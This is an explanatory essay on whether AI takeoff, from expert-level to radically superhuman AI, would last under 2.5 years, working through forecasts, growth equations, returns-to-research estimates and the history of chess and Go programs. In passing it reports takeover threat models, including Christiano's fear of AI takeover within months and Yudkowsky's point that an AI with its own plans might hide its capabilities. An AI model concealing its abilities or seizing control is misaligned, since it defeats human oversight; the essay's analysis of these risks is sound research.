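# Will AI go from expert level to far beyond human within 2.5 years, and what would that mean for pausing?

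## What exactly would have to happen within 2.5 years?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from matching top human experts to being radically superhuman. Forecasts of how long it would last range from months to decades. The question here is whether it will take less than 2.5 years if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The answer bears on whether and when to pause, meaning to halt frontier AI development or the research that makes frontier AI more capable. If takeoff lasted ten years, governments could watch expert-level systems at work, test them and legislate before anything much stronger existed. Most legislatures would struggle to pass even one bill in ten months, so with a takeoff that short, any arrangements for a pause would have to be in place beforehand. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts the argument of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*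 (2014), that a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

By November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Several forecasters revised their dates in response. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including Paul Christiano's. Christiano, an alignment researcher long known as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, now thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

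### The milestones and the default

The table lists four milestones on the way to AI far beyond human level. The tests in the right-hand column come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without any AI |
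| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI good enough at AI research that a company would prefer it alone to the best human researchers working without AI | On 1% of the computing power, it has research taste equal to a staff made up entirely of copies of the top researcher; it is also an AC |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
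| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI vastly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. The forecasters distinguish AC from SAR because they expect AI to take over the coding of experiments before it is good at deciding which ones to run. A TED-AI only has to be able to do any tenth of those remote jobs at once, using half of the AI computing power in the United States.

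To count as an ASI, an AI must exceed the best human in a field by twice as much as that person exceeds the median professional. The forecasters place people on a bell curve of skill and measure these gaps in standard deviations, a unit of spread. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI must be twelve above. No one has ever been that skilled, so the forecasters imagine drawing people endlessly from whatever process produced the human population. Their median professional is also hypothetical, the middle performer if everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. This standard is demanding, and it would be hard to tell when an AI had met it. The forecasters also call their model's conversion of AI research skill into general skill very rough.

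"By default" means that no company or government deliberately slows AI development. The default includes unintended slowdowns, such as those caused by a chip shortage, a recession or a training method that fails, but not a treaty or a voluntary halt. The AI Futures Project's documents used to imply that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project settled on forecasting what happens if things go as fast as is technically feasible. Read strictly, that is a slightly faster world than the default, because it excludes slowdowns from events such as a stock-market crash, which the default allows.

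Takeoff length is also distinct from timelines, which forecast when a milestone arrives. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (spring 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the forecast time between AC and TED-AI hardly changed.

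People can also agree on when takeoff will start but disagree on how long it will last. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) very soon, followed by a long wait before it transforms the real world. Some disputes that sound like they are about takeoff are mostly about a date. When Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil debated in November 2026, their main disagreement, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, was over the chance that an intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%, but neither estimate covers how long the next stage would take.

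A takeoff counts as fast here if it takes less than 2.5 years. This cut-off is arbitrary, but other researchers have used similar ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of an expert survey from the early 2010s, treats a takeoff as fast if machines greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level. Lifland gives probabilities for takeoffs of under one year and under three years, though he starts counting at AC.

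### Clock time, economic output and tasks

According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by the 2.5-year threshold. Many older arguments against fast takeoff are about one that takes hours, so they can be correct without ruling out a takeoff of eighteen months. Usage has since changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the "rapid" position as the view that AI research done by AI could compress years of progress into months or weeks.

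Christiano proposed an economic measure in 2018, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even his slow case would be unprecedented. The measure is appealing because statisticians already track output and nobody has to decide what counts as human-level. But output may lag behind AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily for years but remains too small a part of the whole to move total output until it is close to transforming everything. Such a takeoff would technically be slow, even though the output figures would change abruptly.

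*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the debate, describes a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's chief opponent. Regulators can keep a capable technology out of use for years, so Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. The cars would then never have shown up in the statistics as a warning. He added that an AI with plans of its own might hide how capable it had become.

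In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson counted tasks instead. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means a task counts even if nobody has handed it to AI yet, provided that organisations would profit from doing so and could make the necessary adjustments within a year. Davidson's takeoff started when AI could do 20% of the tasks, weighted by economic value, and finished at 100%. He expected that to take about three years, as Alexander explains in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, with significantly superhuman AI arriving within a year after that. The three years cover the climb to expert level, so they aren't comparable to a 2.5-year cut-off for going from expert level to superintelligence. Only the final year resembles that kind of takeoff.

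Christiano's side of the argument called smooth progress "slow", which is confusing because progress can be continuous, meaning without jumps, at any speed. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, yet the face is steep. He also imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the growth rate is the same. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that smooth progress may even be faster in calendar time, because if useful AI arrives early, developers can use it early to work on the next stage. We therefore can't infer much about whether takeoff will last less than 2.5 years from the plentiful evidence that AI improves gradually.

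### Where the clock starts and stops

The choice of milestones can matter as much as the forecast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist in March 2027, then estimated median dates of July 2027 for SAR and April 2028 for ASI. Their superhuman coder is an earlier, more demanding version of AC. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. Their SAR also has the thirtyfold speed and numbers.

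TED-AI was not among their milestones. It probably comes after SAR, because an AI that beats experts at everything can also do AI research, whereas an AI that excels at research might still have poor vision. For the arithmetic, we can place it in November 2027, when they expected AI to be vastly better than the best human researchers. The endpoint can also be defined differently. Cotra finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery and would rather watch the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Kokotajlo and Lifland give no date for a visible change in that speed, so the last column assumes it comes two years after ASI.

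| Clock starts at | Months to ASI | Months to visible physical change (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | 13 | 37 |
| SAR, July 2027 | 9 | 33 |
| TED-AI, placed in November 2027 | 5 | 29 |

One forecast thus yields durations from five months to more than three years, some shorter than 30 months and some longer. The dates themselves are weak evidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for ASI ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and they have since replaced the model.

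Published figures use different start and end points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, gives a takeoff of 18 months at full speed. This is well under 2.5 years, but it runs from AC to TED-AI, ending when AI has only just overtaken experts. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander uses a "superhuman gap" that starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Different systems could meet that final standard in different fields, such as physics and music. He distinguishes this gap from the "diffusion gap", the time AI of human range needs to spread through the economy.

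Even with the milestones fixed, the starting point is unclear because AI abilities are uneven. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* strictly defined TED-AI as an AI that dominates top experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than about five times the cost. One reader objected that engineers deep in the chip supply chain know things about their own operations that no AI would know by default. An AI might be able to learn such a job in a month with the engineer's help, but still be unable to do it on the first day. On the strict reading, a few scattered jobs like that could delay TED-AI until long after AI had overtaken people at everything important. Greenblatt conceded that his wording left this open. He now means an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, leaving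 aside narrow experience specific to the job. The AI Futures Project's test makes a similar allowance with its three months of preparation.

Unevenness also affects the measured length of takeoff. The last skill to reach expert level sets the date of TED-AI, and by then the AI may be far beyond human level at most other things. Much of the progress toward ASI would then come before TED-AI, and takeoff would look short even if progress was steady. Takeoff could also look longer, if the lagging skill keeps lagging and delays ASI as well. In both cases, a government that waited for TED-AI before acting would probably face systems that had been superhuman in some fields for a while, with coding among the likelier ones.

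From here on, we measure the time from TED-AI, in Greenblatt's looser sense, to ASI. Where a forecaster has measured a different interval, we give its start and end points with the figure.

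## Why might AI progress speed up once AI does the research?

The main reason to expect a takeoff under 2.5 years is that AI would be doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. Researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term they also use for milder cases, where AI helps build the next model but progress speeds up only a little.

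### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI that does AI research as well as its best people, and can run many copies of it at once. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The copies look for better algorithms and training methods. Each one they find raises software efficiency, meaning that the same chips yield more capability. The company can use the gain to run more copies, run them faster or make each one smarter, and then put this larger or better workforce to work on the next improvement.

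None of this guarantees that progress will accelerate. Suppose the chips run a million AI researchers, who take six months to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two million. But the first million have used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling is harder. That doubling takes less than six months only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

AI could also improve the chips themselves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI helps make more of them. These loops are slower because new designs have to wait for a factory, and some need new kinds of machinery. The philosopher Toby Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is developing a successor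 to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chips.

The slower loops still matter over longer periods. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one sector helps research in others, and how a richer economy pays for more research. In its simple simulation, growth became explosive within six years if AI fully automated software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. A takeoff within 2.5 years would therefore probably have to come mainly from software.

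### The growth equation

Most models of the software loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technology:

growth rate of A = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is software efficiency. Its growth rate is the proportional change per year, so a rate that stays constant means steady exponential growth.
- **E** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
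- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they get in one another's way or duplicate work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a fixed group of researchers can manage.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

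With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once research is fully automated, the number of AI researchers that a fixed supply of computing power can run is proportional to A, so E grows in step with A. Substituting A for E gives a growth rate proportional to A^ε, where ε (epsilon) is λ − β.

If ε is above zero, every improvement raises the pace of the next one and progress accelerates. At exactly zero, the pace stays constant. Below zero, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows down, though it may start from a high pace. Many researchers state the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β.)

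When ε is positive, A reaches infinity at a definite date in the equation, which nobody modelling AI seems to expect. Such a curve can still fit well for a long time before it fails, but extrapolating it is risky. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written a month before that date, describes their forecast and notes that the population was still finite.

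### Estimates of the returns to research

The GovAI paper's central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which Li and colleagues use in their illustrations. These values give ε = 0.39 and r of about 1.39. Each time software efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce makes research about 2.6 times as fast, but new ideas also become harder to find, which roughly halves that speed, so the net increase in pace is 31%.

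The estimates build on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large, with estimates ranging from below 1 to above it. Dong Jing's news article *“AI Godfather” Hinton's First RSI Paper* (2026) reports that the GovAI paper's central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields.

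Paper counts are a crude measure because a count of language papers leaves out the work in other fields that language models build on. The "residual connections" inside these models, for example, were heavily inspired by computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort directly, from OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at about 1.3 a year, and its staff at 0.85. Ho and Whitfill gave computing about two-thirds of the weight, so they estimated that research effort grew at around 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, just too low for acceleration. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, and if so the true r is higher.

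The estimate of λ = 1.40 is also odd. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Perhaps AI research does benefit this much from having more researchers, but it seems at least as likely that the data are a poor measure of effort.

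This matters for the length of takeoff because, when software progress is steady, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not either number separately. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on ε, which can vary for the same ratio. If λ were 1 and r still 1.39, β would be 0.72 and ε only 0.28.

Ho and Whitfill also have wider doubts about the equation. Jones devised it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it allows almost any amount of progress in five minutes, but experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments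 than more statistics on old data. For example, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers.

### A worked example

The equation gives a simple formula for the time it takes to multiply software efficiency by a factor F:

time = (1 − F^(−ε)) / (ε × g)

Here g is the growth rate at the start. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. F is set at 1,000, although the real distance from TED-AI to ASI may be quite different. Computing power is held fixed, and the figures leave out any limits from a shortage of chips for experiments or of training data. The middle column starts from Ho and Whitfill's estimate of recent software progress, 1.1 a year, which is about a tripling each year. The right-hand column shows what happens if automation triples that growth rate at the start.

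| ε | Years to a thousandfold gain, starting at g = 1.1 | Years if automation first triples the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| −0.3 | 21 | 7 |

In the row for ε = 0.39, at the slower starting pace, the first tenfold gain takes nearly 17 months, the second takes 7 and the third takes under 3. With ε = −0.3, the three gains take 3, 6 and 12 years.

Whether takeoff lasts less than 2.5 years doesn't depend only on whether r is above 1, the subject of much of the debate about an intelligence explosion. In the row for ε = 0, a large enough initial jump in pace gives a thousandfold gain in 2.1 years with no acceleration afterwards. Even with ε = −0.3, a jump of about 8.5 times would be enough. Takeoff can also last longer than 2.5 years when r is above 1. If β stays at 1.01 and there is no initial jump, a thousandfold gain takes 1.0 years with an r of 1.9 and 3.4 years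 with an r of 1.2. The case above in which λ is 1 and ε is 0.28 takes 2.8 years. So the published central estimates fall on both sides of 2.5 years, even before considering the error around each.

The choice of a thousandfold gain hardly matters if progress is accelerating. With ε = 0.39, a millionfold gain takes 2.3 years, barely longer than a thousandfold one. But the choice matters a great deal if progress is slowing, because with ε = −0.3 a millionfold gain takes 188 years.

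The dates also depend on the starting pace. Li and colleagues assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, while a rate of 1.1 a year means doubling in about 7.6 months. With the same returns to research, efficiency reaches infinity in 16.65 months from their starting pace and in 28 months from the slower one. They stress that their dates are illustrations and show how much luck in when ideas arrive could shift them. Dong reports a similar calculation from the GovAI paper, in which progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if AI fully automated AI research and past returns held. A year of today's progress would then take roughly five weeks. With a starting rate of 1.1 a year and an ε of 0.39, the formula gives 2.1 years to reach that tenfold pace.

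All these periods begin when AI takes over the research, which may happen well before TED-AI. If it does, progress would already have sped up when the takeoff period began, and the right-hand column would be the better guide.

### How quick and how big

Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2023 takeoff report that counted tasks, has since tried to put probabilities on the whole process. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a model for Forethought with three main unknowns: how much the pace jumps when AI takes over the research, how large the returns to research are, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times, each time drawing a random value for each unknown from a range.

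They thought a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years in one. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from both additional chips and better software. If getting from TED-AI to ASI requires about three such years of progress, their estimate implies that a fast takeoff is likely. If it requires ten, their estimate is less informative, because a fast takeoff would need ten years of progress in 2.5 years, which is much easier to achieve than ten years in one.

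The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how far software can improve. Davidson interviewed people, asked them to guess how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. In reply to readers, he acknowledged that the true uncertainty was far wider than his range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% may therefore be too low.

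All of these models count more workers or faster ones, but most people imagine a smarter AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Ord thinks that leaving out intelligence makes the models something of a lower bound, since a company could make its AI smarter if that helped more than running more copies. He seems right that companies have this choice, but that does not show that the published value of r is too low. Intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, and nobody has good data on how much a smarter researcher contributes compared with two ordinary ones.

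### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, with each small improvement immediately helping to produce the next. But a model can't contribute until it has been designed, trained and put to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time and shows that it changes the mathematics.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the gains are. It could do so only if the rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough. If they last half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they last a year, then half a year, then a third, and so on, their total length grows without limit, so efficiency never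 becomes infinite. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case where the rounds do shrink quickly enough. If AI researchers ran on computers whose speed they were doubling, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, in seconds. But scaffold improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same, and better pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months. Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. While people do the research, efficiency grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the rounds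 get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Efficiency finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but a weaker one against a fast takeoff, which needs only a large finite gain. The worked example changes if the pace of research rises only once every six months, when a new generation of AI researchers starts work. With ε = 0.39 and no initial jump, a thousandfold gain then takes 2.7 years instead of 2.2, which puts it past the 2.5-year limit. If automation triples the pace at the start, the gain takes 1.1 years instead of 0.7. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, a fixed three-month delay prevents efficiency from ever becoming infinite, but the number of digits needed to write it down eventually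 doubles about every 6.4 months.

Ord also doubts that a single power of A describes the feedback correctly. Other equally simple equations give faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity, even without any delay. We can't distinguish these equations by measuring returns over a short stretch, because later growth depends on how the returns change along the way. He suggests requiring frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

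Ord does not conclude that automated research would be safe or slow. Even if it only made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

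## How far is it from expert level to radically superhuman?

The length of takeoff depends on how far AI has to improve as well as how fast it improves. At a constant growth rate, a takeoff that needs a ten-thousandfold gain in software efficiency lasts twice as long as one that needs a hundredfold gain. Nobody knows the distance from expert level to radically superhuman, and researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring it.

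The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, expects AI to go from expert level to radically superhuman quickly. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues that human ability is far below the limit of what is possible. The width of the birth canal limited how large evolution could make the brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The essay also cites AI's track record, claiming that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips every human at it, either immediately or "very soon afterwards".

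Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the essay's comments. He thought the claim had so far been false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding, recognising dogs in pictures and buying things online. He agreed that people underestimate how much room there is above human ability, but said the sentence made a false claim in favour of a faster takeoff.

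### Chess, Go and image recognition

A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbolic and gave some dates. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far superior. Go programs could arguably play by 2009, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible continuations of a game. They took about eight years to become far better than any human. Image recognition took about five years, from 2012 to 2017.

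These figures depend on what counts as being able to do the task. The defender also imagined a job that requires an error rate below 10%, where a skilled person manages about 5%. AlexNet, the 2012 program, made too many errors to do that job. Programs good enough for it arrived in 2014 or 2015 and were immediately faster and cheaper than people and never got tired, so by this criterion the crossing took almost no time.

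AI Impacts has used stricter criteria, using human scores to set each end of the human performance range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against one another. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because Go programs rarely entered human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares programs with five volunteers and one trained annotator.

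| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Comparable to human players, mid-1960s | Far superior | About 40 |
| Chess | Beginner's rating of about 800, 1957 | Rating above the best human's, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Programs using tree search, 2009 | Far superior, 2017 | 8 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Better than the top player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Images | AlexNet, 2012 | Far superior, about 2017 | 5 |
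| Images | Better than untrained people, 2012 | Better than a trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |
| Images | Under 10% errors, 2014 or 2015 | Faster and cheaper than people | Almost none |

Most of these intervals begin with beginners or middling players, but takeoff begins when AI matches top experts. For chess, the relevant period starts around 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program's rating was 3558. The leading programs gained about 47 points a year over that period, compared with about 43 a year between 1957 and 2006, so they didn't speed up much after passing people. (The 1957 rating comes from a diagram with no stated source.)

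Chess also shows how demanding the AI Futures Project's standard for ASI is. The highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, is 682 points above 2200, a common benchmark for professional level. If we treat 2200 as the median professional, a chess ASI would have to be twice that far above Carlsen, at about 4,250. In 2020, fourteen years after programs had overtaken people, the best program was only halfway from Carlsen's rating to that mark, although the rating formula implies that it would score about 98% against him. Rating points are only a rough substitute for the standard deviations in the project's definition, but a machine can clearly be unbeatable for a long time before it meets that definition.

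Go programs improved much faster at the top level than chess programs did. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that they took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Grace reports that by October a newer program could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That corresponds to a gain of about 360 rating points in five months, which would have taken chess programs nearly eight years. Go programs therefore went from expert level to far beyond it in about two years, within the 2.5-year limit, while chess programs took far longer.

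MIRI's essay adds that AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human. But that was the length of one training run, and a forecast of takeoff also has to include the years of research needed to learn how to set up such a run.

The defender eventually suggested a milder sentence, saying that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. Greenblatt thought that was reasonable. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thought it greatly complicated the essay's case for an AI takeover. MIRI still had the original sentence on its website in July 2026. "A handful of years" could be two or five, so even the version both sides accepted is consistent with a takeoff shorter or longer than 2.5 years.

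### Why the record may mislead

The record may make takeoff look slower than it would be, because human researchers made all of this progress. If AI does the research, forty years of chess programming might take a few years or less. Few people worked on computer chess in the 1960s, whereas an AI company could put a large share of its automated workforce on any skill that lagged.

Evidence from games may also make takeoff look too fast. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. Most important work isn't like that. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a coding task is easier to grade than a research task, because a test can show whether a program works but not whether a piece of research advances its field. Even in games, AI can take a long time to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range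 in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level in that video game.

AI can also pass people on a benchmark before it does so in practice. Programs passed the trained annotator on ImageNet, the standard collection of test pictures, in 2015. But AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real-world use, even though the models did well on existing tests. So the three years in the table measure progress on one set of pictures and are only weak evidence about progress in vision generally.

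Faster chips also helped in the past, especially in chess, where the record spans half a century of hardware improvement. A takeoff driven by software would not get the same help within 2.5 years, so in this respect the record makes it look faster than it would be. This bias probably matters less than the switch from human to AI researchers, but we can't measure either effect from the record.

### Counting the research that remains

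Another way to measure the distance is by how long people would need to cover it without help from AI. In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that, with computing power and the number of researchers held fixed, people would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 years to reach ASI.

They nevertheless expected AI to cover both stretches in about nine months. They thought that by the start of the second stretch, AI would be making software progress 250 times as fast as people could alone. At that pace, work that would take people 95 years takes four and a half months. By the end of the stretch, they expected AI to be making progress 2,000 times as fast as people could.

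The distance is very uncertain. Their 80% interval for the second stretch runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. At 250 times the human pace, that work would take anywhere from less than four days to 4,000 years. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

Some researchers think the distance could be tiny because a new kind of AI, closer to the way the brain learns, will replace today's language models. One guess is that its first impressive version would be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away from ASI. Greenblatt doubts this because he expects early versions to be inefficient and developers to combine them with existing methods, which would make the new approach's progress through the human range gradual. The history of Go seems to partly support him, since programs using older methods had reached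 a respectable level before AlphaGo. But AlphaGo then passed through the top of the human range, the part that matters for takeoff, in months.

### Standard deviations per tenfold

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, tries to connect the distance directly to the growth of AI by asking how many standard deviations of human ability AI gains each time effective compute grows tenfold. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software efficiency, so doubling software efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

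His evidence from Go is the training of AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40, one version went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. If about 100,000 people play, the thousandth-best is 2.3 standard deviations above the median player and the best is 4.3, so the program gained about 2 standard deviations. By hour 40 it had used a little under three times as much computing as by hour 15. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computing would bring a gain of about 4 standard deviations.

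Greenblatt warns that comparing moments within one training run can make progress look faster than it is. The final AlphaGo Zero was a larger model that trained for much longer, and it seems to have needed more computing to reach the same levels. He therefore gives a range of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing for AlphaZero, the programs that learn a game by playing against themselves. For AI that matches top humans in all areas, he expects only about 1.2. He calls the analysis speculative, and it mostly leaves out innovations that would make an AI smarter but much more expensive to run.

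*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives a higher figure, slightly more than 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. It estimates that the human range from three standard deviations below average to three above spans nearly two factors of ten. It also treats the chance of success at any one task as an S-shaped curve, so an AI that improves steadily would fail at a task almost every time for a long while, and soon afterwards succeed almost every time. This may partly explain why progress on a narrow task can look so sudden.

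Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median professional, so an ASI must be 8 above the best human. If each tenfold gain moves AI up 1.2 standard deviations, which is Greenblatt's figure, going from the best human to ASI takes 6.7 factors of ten, or a gain of about 4.6 million times. If each tenfold gain moves AI up 4 standard deviations, it takes only a hundredfold gain. At Greenblatt's figure, the thousandfold gain in the previous section's worked example would take AI just 3.6 standard deviations past the best human, less than halfway to ASI.

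### When the distance matters

How much this disagreement affects the length of takeoff depends on ε, the exponent in the growth equation, which is positive when progress accelerates. The table shows the time to gain 8 standard deviations. As before, software efficiency starts growing at 1.1 a year, automation triples that pace, and the chip supply stays fixed.

| Standard deviations per tenfold | Gain needed | Years if ε = 0.39 | Years if ε = 0 | Years if ε = −0.3 |
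|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 times | 0.65 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 0.76 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 million times | 0.78 | 4.7 | 100 |

With ε = 0.39, takeoff lasts eight or nine months whichever estimate of the distance is right. The distance matters somewhat more if the pace can rise only every six months, when a new generation of AI researchers starts work, but takeoff still lasts only 1.0 to 1.5 years, well short of 2.5. Even with weak acceleration (ε = 0.1), takeoff lasts 1.1 to 2.4 years if improvement is continuous.

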